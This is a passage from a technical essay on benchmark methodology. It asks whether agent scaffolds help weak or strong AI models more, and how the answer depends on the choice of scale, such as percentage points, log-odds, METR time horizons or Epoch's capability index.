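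Opus gained more than Haiku in points, failures removed and log-odds, however server failures are treated. Only relative gain changes the order. But the difference may not be real. Starace's regression estimates each model's log-odds gain from planner-actor-rater over both GAIA levels together. With server failures counted as wrong, Haiku's gain was 0.015 below Opus's, with a standard error of 0.24, which is not a detectable difference. With those failures left out, it was 0.53 below, with a standard error of 0.27, which is barely significant. In this comparison, the treatment of server failures matters more than the choice among points, failures removed and log-odds.

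The regression also implicitly sets a gain scale, because its test for equal scaffold effects is a test for equal log-odds gains. A model that goes from 10% to 20% and another that goes from 50% to 60% both gain 10 points, but their log-odds gains are 0.81 and 0.41, so with enough data the test would detect an interaction between model and scaffold. Equal log-odds gains can likewise show up as an interaction in an analysis of points.

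### Interactions that no scale can remove

Psychologists have encountered the same problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments in which people forget faster under one condition than another. The experimenter measures the probability of a correct answer to learn how much information is left in memory, but nobody knows exactly how one depends on the other. Loftus drew four plausible curves linking the two. With the same data, two of them preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

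Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if it vanishes under some change of scale that stretches or squeezes the scores but keeps them in the same order. Their example, borrowed from Loftus, is a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h is the same gain in speed as going from 60 to 70 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. Whether the two gains differ depends on whether the driver cares about speed or time.

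The difference between the gains in the invented case above is removable in this sense. Raising every score to the power 0.62 preserves their order, and both models then gain 0.15. Nobody would choose such a scale, but it shows that we cannot tell from the four scores alone which model gained more.

Loftus found one kind of interaction that no such change can remove, the crossover. It can appear in either of two graphs. With the scaffolds along the bottom and one line per model, the lines cross if the models swap places. With the models along the bottom and one line per scaffold, the lines cross if a scaffold helps one model and hurts the other. Rescaling can't turn a gain into a loss or change which model finished ahead. A model that starts below another and finishes above it has therefore gained more on every scale, because it rises through every score that the other does and more.

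Several of the GAIA results are crossovers, in which the same change of scaffold helps one model and hurts another. At Level 1, with server failures left out, switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor halved Haiku's score and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 66% to 80%, and the confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero. If the failures count as wrong, however, Sonnet's gain shrinks to 7 points and its interval includes zero. The Level 2 crossover is more secure. Haiku did better with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor (confidence interval 12 to 29 points), while Gemini did worse (4 to 19 points), and both differences hold under all of Starace's ways of handling the failures. The finding that these scaffolds suit different models does not depend on the choice of scale.

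*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick way to check for a crossover. A comparison of two models under two scaffolds has three effects: the average difference between the models, the average difference between the scaffolds, and the interaction. The smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. If the interaction is the smallest, a change of scale can remove it.

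The SWE-bench Verified scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, compiled by Hu and colleagues, fail this check. The scaffold added 9.5 points on average, and the stronger model led by 8.1 on average. The comparable figure for the interaction, half the difference between the two gains, is 4.1. But the weaker model gained more on all four common scales. On a scale that reversed the order, the four points between 66% and 70%, which only the stronger model covered, would have to count for more than the twelve points between 53% and 65%, which only the weaker model covered. Removability is a weak objection here because only such a strange scale would change the result.

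Knowing something about the curve that links ability to scores would narrow the possibilities. Scores on many benchmarks probably follow an S-shape as models improve, rising slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Loftus showed that knowing the curve is S-shaped is not enough, because it steepens in one part and flattens in another. But if both models are on the flattening part and the stronger one gains more points, it has also gained more ability, because the same gain in ability adds fewer points at higher scores. On the steepening part, a weaker model that gains more points has likewise gained more ability. If the weaker model gains more points on the flattening part, or the stronger one does on the steepening part, the result is ambiguous, because the shape of the curve could produce it even if both models gained the same ability.

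Floors and ceilings are the most familiar version of this problem, but Wagenmakers and colleagues describe them as a symptom of a more general one that also affects scores in the middle of the range. In some experiments an interaction is certain to appear. People forget nearly everything after a long enough delay, however well they learned it, so groups that start apart must converge. Similarly, UserHarness brought GPT-5.4-mini to within 0.2 points of Gemini, so it was bound to add more points to GPT-5.4-mini, which had started further back. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered 0.3 percentage points more of the questions correctly, its gain would have been larger on every possible scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues put interactions on the border between removable and nonremovable in a separate class.

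With at least three models and three scaffolds, another test, called double cancellation, can reveal an interaction that no rescaling can remove, even when no lines cross. Suppose that, on some scale, every score is a model's strength plus a scaffold's strength. Let the models be P, Q and R and the scaffolds *a*, *b* and *c*. If R with *b* scores at least as high as Q with *c*, and Q with *a* scores at least as high as P with *b*, then R with *a* must score at least as high as P with *c*, because Q and *b* cancel when the two inequalities are added. In one of Loftus's invented tables the first two conditions hold, but R with *a* scores 50% and P with *c* scores 55%, so no rescaling can remove the interaction. *Harness-Bench*, with ten models and seven scaffolds, would allow 4,200 such tests, one for each choice of three models and three scaffolds, though some could easily fail by chance with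 a single run per task.

### Odds ratios beside raw rates

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports results on more than one scale. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which measure how often a model avoids biased answers, answers truthfully, refuses only the requests it should refuse, and resists agreeing with the user's opinions. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored responses in all.

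Map-reduce was the only scaffold with a large average effect. It has the model split a question into sub-questions, answer each separately and combine the answers. It lowered the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%. Gringras reports this as a drop of 7.3 percentage points, as one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions (1 divided by 0.073), and as an odds ratio of 0.64. The percentage-point drop is meant for people deploying the scaffold, and the odds ratio is for testing statistical significance.

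The pooled rates imply an odds ratio of 0.69, but the regression gives 0.64. They differ because the regression compares responses within the same model and benchmark, and odds ratios, like shares of failures removed, can't simply be averaged across groups with different baselines. A reader can't calculate the number of extra unsafe responses from the 0.64 alone.

Near a ceiling, the same gain can look small on one scale and large on another. On ambiguous questions in the bias benchmark, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A scaffold in which a critic reviews each answer raised the share of correct answers from 96.8% to 98.6%. That gain of 1.8 points is within the two-point margin that Gringras uses to treat a scaffold as equivalent to asking directly. But the odds ratio is 2.40, and the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from 3.2% to 1.4%.

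Gringras's results for individual models include a case where the point scale shows almost no interaction but the other scales do. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15.5 points, from 85.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1 points, from 70.2%, so either model would give about one extra unsafe response for every six or seven questions. But Opus's rate of unsafe responses doubled, from 14.8% to 30.3%, while DeepSeek's grew by half, from 29.8% to 44.9%. Measured by relative gain, DeepSeek lost slightly more, keeping 78% of its original score while Opus kept 82%.

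On the benchmark for resisting the user's opinions, map-reduce produced a crossover, with Opus falling from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rising from 11.0% to 29.8%. With about 500 questions per score, each change is more than five standard errors from zero. The average change over the five models tested was only +0.4 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled. The crossover means that the models responded differently, but it doesn't explain why. Four of the five models finished between 29.8% and 33.4% after starting between 11% and 49%, so the scaffold may have overridden much of what distinguished them. If so, Llama's gain is weak evidence of how well it can use a scaffold.

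### Which scale answers which question?

Point gain is the number of extra tasks solved per hundred attempted. A company with a fixed queue of bugs and a fixed value for each fix needs only this number to compare what the scaffold is worth with each model. In the invented case, the scaffold is worth twice as much to the company when used with the strong model as with the weak one.

Relative gain is the right measure for cost per success, provided that failures cost little to recognise and can be retried. The scaffold cuts the average number of attempts per success from 20 to about 7 for the weak model, and from 2 to about 1.4 for the strong one. If every attempt in a given setup costs the same, the scaffold lowers the weak model's cost per success as long as it less than triples the cost of an attempt, and the strong model's only if it raises that cost by less than 40%.

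This makes the scaffold's cost as important as its gain. At GAIA Level 2, excluding server failures, planner-actor-rater multiplied Sonnet's success rate by 1.42. But this combination cost $0.97 per correct answer, more than any other pairing of model and scaffold at that level, including Sonnet with ReAct. The scaffold must therefore have raised the cost of an attempt by more than 42%. The costs are Starace's estimates from token counts and list prices, so they are rough.

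The share of failures removed matters most when each failure causes a lot of work. If a person has to find and repair every bad result, raising the success rate from 96% to 98% halves the repair work, although it adds only two points. The share is much less useful at the bottom of the range. A model that goes from 1% to 5% has removed only about 4% of its failures, even though it has gone from solving one task in a hundred to solving one in twenty.

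Log-odds gain is the usual choice for claims about underlying ability. In the simplest form of item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. If that form is right, equal log-odds gains mean equal gains in ability. Log-odds gain also has a practical advantage over relative gain because it treats successes and failures alike. Counting failures instead of successes changes the sign of the log-odds gain but not its size, whereas a tripling of successes in the weak model is only an 11% cut in failures. Both scales break down when the baseline is zero, so Cho's small Qwen model, which started at 0%, has an infinite gain on either.

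### Is any scale the right one?

Loftus calls response probability "not intrinsically interesting" because it matters only for what it reflects about the theory under test, and he would say the same of these scores. By that standard, a claim that scaffolds raise weak models' ability more than strong models' needs either a crossover or a justified curve linking ability to scores. Most of the comparisons between weak and strong models have neither.

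That standard suits memory research better than it suits the use of agents. People who pay for fixed bugs care about the success rate itself, so it is the right scale for their decision. The argument that no scale is privileged applies mainly to general statements such as "scaffolds help weak models more", which usually aren't tied to a decision. For such statements, agreement across all four scales is a reasonable minimum. The theory-of-mind averages point in the same direction on all four, though only barely on failures removed, and the comparison of Haiku with Opus doesn't.

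Forecasters want to apply a gain measured on one set of tasks to another, so the best scale for them is the one that keeps the gain most nearly constant. Researchers can test which scale does this, and GAIA's Levels 1 and 2 offer a small example. With server failures excluded, switching from ReAct to planner-actor-rater changed Opus's log-odds by −0.16 at Level 1 and by +1.40 at Level 2. The confidence interval at Level 1 allows for a small gain, but not one close to the gain at Level 2. The changes in points also differ widely, at −2 and +28. Part of the difference may come from the different tools that ReAct had, but for this model and scaffold, neither scale would have let forecasters predict the gain on harder questions from the gain on easier ones.

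If a study publishes every raw score and the number of tasks behind it, readers can calculate whichever gain suits their purpose. Starace does this for all thirty combinations of model, scaffold and level. Readers can't convert a point gain to another scale without its baseline, or an odds ratio without the underlying rates.

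## Do time horizons and ability scales remove the problem?

Two widely cited measures of AI progress use scales other than percentages. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that gives each model a capability score. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Both measures account for task difficulty, which a raw score doesn't. But both also assume a particular curve linking ability to success, and that assumption can determine which of two models appears to gain more from a scaffold.

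### Ability minus difficulty

Both measures build on item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different tests. In its simplest version, called the Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability and every question has a difficulty, in the same units. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

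If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if ability is two units higher, and falls to 27% if ability is one unit lower. The formula can be rearranged as log-odds of success = ability − difficulty, so each extra unit of ability adds one to the log-odds on every question.

Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they have a computer search for the values that make the observed results most likely. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 88% on an easy test, and B and C score 27% and 73% on a hard one. If all the questions within a test are equally difficult and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B's score on the hard test puts its ability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's score puts its ability one unit above the difficulty, at 4. A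 and C never took the same test, but the formula predicts that A would score 5% on the hard one and C would score 98% on the easy one.

To compare scaffold gains, researchers can treat a model with a scaffold as a separate test-taker. If a scaffold raises A's ability by one unit, A's score rises by 23 points on the easy test and by 7 on the hard one. If it also raises C's ability by one unit, C's score on the easy test rises by 1 point. The ability gain is the same in all three cases, even though the score gains are very different.

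An ability scale can express a scaffold's gain as a single number only if the scaffold adds about the same log-odds to easy and hard tasks. On GAIA, planner-actor-rater helped Claude Opus 4.7 far more at Level 2 than at Level 1, so no single number can describe its gain at both levels. Starace's regression was a form of item response theory, and it still showed that scaffolds affected some models more than others.

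### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation, in which a model's score on a benchmark is a logistic function of

slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark's score rises as a model's capability improves. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, and old and new models have few in common, so a simple average of scores would not compare them fairly. The index puts all the models on one scale, whose units and zero are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed how it sets the scale.

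To convert a log-odds gain on one benchmark into a capability gain, a researcher has to divide it by that benchmark's slope. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If a scaffold adds 0.9 to a model's log-odds, the capability gain is 0.9 units on an older benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 0.6 units on a benchmark with a slope of 1.5.

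Epoch's method treats each benchmark as a single question, so it can also give misleading gains on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, half of a benchmark's tasks might have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of +3. If a scaffold raises one model's ability from −3 to −2 and another's from 0 to 1, the weaker model's overall score goes from 25% to 37%, and the stronger model's goes from 50% to 55%. In log-odds, the weaker model seems to gain almost three times as much, because the stronger one starts between tasks it nearly always solves and tasks it nearly always fails. Dividing by the slope doesn't help, because it scales both gains by the same factor. A researcher with results for every task could fit the abilities correctly and find equal gains.

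The more basic difficulty is that choosing a curve for the ability scale also means choosing between points and log-odds. Epoch chose the logistic curve by convention. Lewis notes that when Epoch tried a straight line with limits at 0 and 100%, it fit practically as well, with both curves explaining about 86 or 87% of the variation in scores. On a single benchmark, a straight line makes capability gains proportional to point gains, while the logistic curve makes them proportional to log-odds gains. For the invented scaffold that raised a weak model from 5% to 15% and a strong one from 50% to 70%, the strong model has the larger capability gain under the straight line, and the weak model has the larger gain under the logistic curve.

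### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR replaces the abstract difficulty number with a measured one, the time human professionals take to complete a task. The version of its test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed them. Typically about four professionals attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks this produced no usable figure, so METR used an expert's value instead.

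METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the AI side. Each model attempts each task six times, with a scaffold that METR picks for it, so a published horizon describes a model and a scaffold together. METR then fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task gets twice as long:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, *a* reflects how good the model is, and *b* is the log-odds lost each time *t* doubles. The horizon is the *t* at which the probability of success is 50%, or log-odds of zero, so it equals 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

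A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

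Suppose a scaffold adds *d* to the log-odds at every task length. By the same formula, the new horizon is 2^((*a* + *d*)/*b*), which equals the old horizon multiplied by 2^(*d*/*b*). If *d* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.6, the horizon doubles 1.25 times, which is a factor of about 2.4. A model with a one-hour horizon ends up at about 2 hours 23 minutes, and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 68%.

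The multiplier depends on *b*, so the same scaffold effect can produce different multipliers for different models. The table shows three models that all start with a one-hour horizon and gain 0.75 in log-odds.

| Log-odds lost per doubling (*b*) | Doublings gained | Horizon multiplied by | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.88 | 3.7 | 3 h 40 min |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 2 h 23 min |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 1 h 47 min |

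All three models gained 18 points on one-hour tasks. The first model's horizon grew most because its success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, so the same gain moves its horizon to much longer tasks.

METR's original method estimates a separate slope *b* for each model. Alexander Barry, a METR researcher, tried a single slope for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian compared the two versions on held-out tasks. The shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. If the slopes are about equal, researchers comparing scaffold gains should use a shared one, because equal log-odds gains then multiply the time horizon by the same factor.

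Separate slopes can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when it succeeds on more tasks. In an example from Lewis, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length. By the same logic, a scaffold that fixed only a strong model's careless errors on short tasks could lower its measured horizon. With *b* held fixed, extra successes can only raise the horizon.

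Changes in time horizon can be compared as ratios or as differences, and the choice can change which model appears to have gained more. If a scaffold takes a weak model from 10 to 40 minutes and a strong one from 4 to 12 hours, the weak model's gain is larger as a ratio (4x against 3x) but smaller as a difference (half an hour against eight hours). Lewis shows that treating hours as units of capability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so by that measure a single release was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

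Doublings seem the more sensible unit, partly because the time people need for a task tends to grow by a constant factor with each step in how hard they find it. Lewis found that each extra 6 points on METR's suite corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so counting doublings is close to counting point gains on that set of tasks. A different mix of short and long tasks would change how many points a doubling corresponds to.

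### Between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results, on the condition that longer tasks never became easier on average. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, estimated partly from the AIs' results, so it can be harder or easier than others of the same length.

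The curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

The same gain in log-odds can multiply a model's horizon by much more if the model starts in the flat stretch. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 0.1 in log-odds inside the flat stretch and 0.6 outside it, and a scaffold adds 0.75 to the log-odds of two models, one with a 3-minute horizon and one with a 2-hour horizon. The first model needs only 0.33 to get from 3 to 30 minutes, where the flat stretch ends, and the remaining 0.42 takes it to about 49 minutes. Its horizon has grown sixteenfold, while the other model's has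 grown 2.4-fold to just under five hours. Comparing these multipliers would suggest that the scaffold mostly helps weak models, even though both models gained the same 0.75 in log-odds.

This affects METR's published figures less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. They match because METR's straight-line method estimates ability from a model's results on all the tasks, most of which lie outside the flat stretch. Equal multipliers in METR's published horizons therefore correspond to nearly equal gains in ability as the Rasch model defines it, but the minutes themselves are misleading. The flexible curve substantially changed the horizon estimates for the six AIs that METR placed between 2 and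 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agreed.

The flat stretch may reflect METR's suite more than AI in general. METR assembled the suite from separate collections. According to Lewis, the easiest quarter is mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest comes from a collection of longer jobs. A new suite could have its flat stretch somewhere else or have none. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes humans leaves out a lot of what makes it hard. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, that figure would be about 60%.

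### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one with units of constant size. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale because one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. People need such a scale to say that progress is speeding up or that one release was a bigger step than another. A benchmark score has units of constant size as a score, but it is supposed to measure a skill such as programming, which is in turn supposed to reflect something broader. If both connections are loose, a higher score is still evidence of a better model, but the size of the gap is very weak evidence of how much better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

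Lewis argues that the missing units item response theory seems to provide come from the curve it assumes. The strict Rasch model, which uses the same curve for every question, gives a real interval scale, but its unit is the log-odds of answering test questions, which Lewis calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Letting each question have its own curve can accommodate any benchmark, but the resulting numbers only rank the models. Epoch's index is in between, because its curves have the same shape but different slopes.

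The main reply is that most conclusions don't depend on fine distinctions, and Lewis partly agrees. Changing the curve would alter the gap between two neighbouring models but not the broad trend. Epoch's index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Time horizons have also held up reasonably well. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures were mostly within the earlier confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with various allowances for errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double never changed by as much as 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

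That reply works for trends across years of releases but is much less helpful for scaffold comparisons. An ordinal scale can show that a scaffold improved a model, since this only requires the scores to be in the right order, but claiming that it improved one model more than another requires comparing the sizes of two gaps, which an ordinal scale can't do. Unless there is a crossover, the conclusion depends at least partly on the curve.

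Still, researchers can test the choice of curve against results. Chess organisations once used a normal curve to calculate ratings, but switched to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. The curves differ mainly in how likely they make rare events, and Lewis thinks AI benchmarks are too noisy there to show which curve fits better. A crossed scaffold study with many repeated attempts at very easy and very hard tasks could compare the curves better. It would also show directly whether the scaffold adds a constant amount to the log-odds.

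### Compute as a common currency

Another approach is to express a scaffold gain as the extra training a model would have needed to improve by the same amount. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare very different improvements made after training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds.

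Suppose a developer trains a series of similar models with increasing amounts of compute. The model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% with a plain scaffold and 55% with an elaborate one. If the model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 55% with the plain scaffold, the elaborate scaffold raised the first model's score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute did. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

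The method's big advantage for comparing models is that the compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on how scores are scaled. It only requires finding two setups with equal scores, and those scores remain equal in points, log-odds or any other rescaling. Computation also has a real zero and real units.

It is hard to compare scaffold gains across models by converting each gain into an equivalent increase in training compute. For the strong model, researchers need a still stronger one from the same series, and if the strong model is already the largest, they have to extrapolate. The models in a series also usually differ in their data and later training as well as in compute, so researchers can attribute improvements to compute that came from elsewhere. On agent benchmarks, the estimate also depends on which plain scaffold they use for the larger models. Small errors in the scaffold gain can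 also change the estimate substantially. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, an error of 2.5 points in the gain changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

The result also doesn't measure usefulness. Lewis makes this point about a related measure, effective compute, which is how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one. A model that needs a tenth of the compute to match another isn't ten times as capable. Likewise, tenfold gains for a small model and a large one are equal in training compute, but they may differ greatly in how much they help a user.

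### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR has warned since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. The suite has few very long tasks, so a strong model solves most of its tasks, and METR has to rely largely on the fitted curve to estimate the task length at which the model's success falls to 50%. A model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 40 hours if *b* is 0.6 but only 23 hours if *b* is 0.9.

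Time-horizon estimates become much less precise as horizons lengthen. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was then about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, while a scaffold that multiplied the horizon by 2.4 would add only about 1.3 doublings. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, METR notes, but a suite can't show much of a gain for a model that already solves nearly all of its tasks.

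METR responded in November with new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the main changes. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

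Longer tasks give strong models room to improve, so a scaffold's effect on those models should be easier to see. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the near-straight relationship between human time and AI difficulty isn't guaranteed to continue past the roughly 30 hours that the older suite covers. If difficulty barely rises with human time between, say, 50 and 200 hours, a small scaffold gain could multiply a strong model's horizon many times over, just as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can for a weak model. A scaffold's multiplier doesn't change if all the human times are too long by the same factor, but if only the longest are wrong, both *b* and the multiplier will be wrong too.

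## How do benchmark floors and ceilings distort the comparison?

METR's older suite leaves the strongest models little room to show a gain, and every benchmark with a fixed list of tasks has a similar limit at each end. If a scaffold adds one unit to the log-odds of success of any model that uses it, the change in a model's score depends on its starting score.

| Baseline | With the scaffold | Point gain | Tasks needed to detect the gain |
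|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | about 510 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | about 65 |
| 97% | 98.9% | 1.9 | about 900 |

The last column gives the number of tasks a study needs for 80% power if the two scores come from separate sets of tasks. Random error is smaller near the ends of the range. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.7 points at a score of 97% and 5 points at 50%. But the gain shrinks faster than the error, so a study with 100 tasks would probably detect the improvement at 50% and miss it at 2% and 97%.

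The difficulty of the benchmark can therefore decide which model seems to gain more. On a hard benchmark, the weak model is near the floor and the strong one is in the middle, so a scaffold appears to help the strong model more. On an easy benchmark, the same scaffold appears to help the weak model more because the strong one is near the ceiling. No scaffold can add more than 3 points to a score of 97%, whether or not it adds a constant amount of log-odds.

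### Scores near zero

A model that scores zero may still be able to do some of the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% will fail all of 50 tasks about one time in twenty. If a model solves none of the 50 alone and 3 with a scaffold, the scaffold may not have helped, because three successes placed at random across the two runs would all fall in the scaffold run 12% of the time.

A zero baseline makes relative and log-odds gains infinite. To avoid this, statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to every count, but with few tasks the result depends heavily on luck. After the correction, the log-odds are −4.6 for 0 out of 50 and −3.5 for 1 out of 50, so one lucky success in the baseline run changes the gain by 1.1, more than the whole effect in the table above.

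A zero baseline distorts the comparison less when the gain is very large, as with Cho's small Qwen model, which went from 0 to 14 of 24 tasks. A score of 0 on 24 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%, and even from 12% the gain would be more than 40 points.

The baseline setup can itself create a floor. On WebArena, a test in which agents use copies of real websites, Guo and colleagues list scores for models on their own and for the same models inside published agent systems. GPT-4o went from 13.1% to 54.6%, and Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 5.6% to 48.5%. Both gained about 42 or 43 points, but Llama multiplied its score by 8.7 and GPT-4o by 4.2. When both baselines are this low, the point gain is mostly the final score, and the relative gain depends on a very small denominator. The systems also differ in their search budgets and training data, so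 we can't tell from these figures what one scaffold does for both models.

All-or-nothing grading pushes scores towards the floor on long tasks. Suppose each task has ten independent steps, and a model must get all ten right to pass. A weak model that gets each step right half the time passes 0.1% of tasks, and a strong model that gets 90% of steps right passes 35%. If a scaffold raises the weak model's rate per step to 60% and the strong model's to 95%, the weak model's pass rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points and the strong model's by 25, even though the weak model improved more on each step.

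| Grading | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each step | 50% to 60% (+10 points) | 90% to 95% (+5 points) |
| All ten steps required | 0.1% to 0.6% (+0.5 points) | 35% to 60% (+25 points) |

The weak model gains more under one kind of grading, and the strong model gains far more under the other. A similar effect may explain why, in *Harness-Bench*, stronger models varied less across scaffolds than weaker ones under partial credit but not when only fully completed tasks counted. A weak model that rarely completes a task has little room to vary on the stricter measure.

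Partial credit can reward easy opening steps that don't lead to a solution, and it moves strong models' scores closer to the ceiling. Reporting results with and without partial credit, as Yao and colleagues did, lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the grading method.

### Guessing floors

On a two-choice question, random guessing is right half the time, so the floor is 50%. If a model knows the answers to a share *K* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is *K* + (1 − *K*)/2. A model that scores 60% knows 20% of the answers, and one that scores 80% knows 60%, so a 20-point gain in score corresponds to a 40-point gain in knowledge. With three choices, the floor is 33% and each point of score corresponds to 1.5 points of knowledge.

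By this formula, the scaffolds that Qian and colleagues tested raised the share of answers GPT-5.4-mini knew on BigToM, a two-choice test, from about 1% to 78%. Code answered nearly all of the questions in the model's place, so the gain mostly measures how well the builders turned the benchmark into rules.

GPT-5.4-mini's baseline on MMToM-QA, another two-choice test, was 41% on 600 questions. That is more than four standard errors below 50%, so the model wasn't just guessing. Some answers may have been in a form that the grading software couldn't read. If it couldn't read 18% of them and the rest were random guesses, the expected score would be 41%. The model may also have misread questions, since some ask for the least likely explanation and others for the most likely one. All 57 scaffolds built for GPT-5.4-mini enforced an answer format, and 45 had special handling for questions like these.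 Those 45 scored 9 points higher on average than the other 12, although they probably differed in other ways too.

GPT-5.4-mini gained 28 points on MMToM-QA with a scaffold, but the first 9 only raised its score to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The scaffold could have produced those 9 points just by putting answers in a form the scorer could read. Researchers can check this by counting the unreadable answers in the baseline run.

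Gemini-3.5-flash also scored at chance on BigToM, although it led GPT-5.4-mini by 51 points on MuMA-ToM. Given that gap, something about the plain prompt or the BigToM questions probably held both models' scores down. BigToM accounted for 96% of Gemini's average gain across the four benchmarks.

Researchers could separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's by running the finished scaffold with a program that answers at random in place of the model. Any score above chance would come from the scaffold's code.

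### Fixed failures and broken successes

A scaffold can turn failures into successes, but it can also turn successes into failures. Let *B* be the baseline score. Suppose the scaffold fixes a share *f* of the tasks that the model failed and breaks a share *k* of the tasks that it solved. The fixed tasks add *f*(1 − *B*) to the score and the broken ones subtract *kB*, so

gain = *f*(1 − *B*) − *kB*

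A scaffold that fixes half of all failures and breaks 5% of successes would raise a model with a 20% baseline by 39 points and one at 80% by 6, but lower one at 95% by about 2. The fix and break rates are the same for all three models, but the strongest has few failures to fix and many successes to break.

The gain reaches zero when *B* = *f*/(*f* + *k*), which is 91% in this example. Above that baseline the scaffold lowers the score, even though it still fixes half of the remaining failures. If a scaffold affects two models alike, with the same *f* and *k*, the weaker model always gains more, by (*f* + *k*) times the difference between their baselines.

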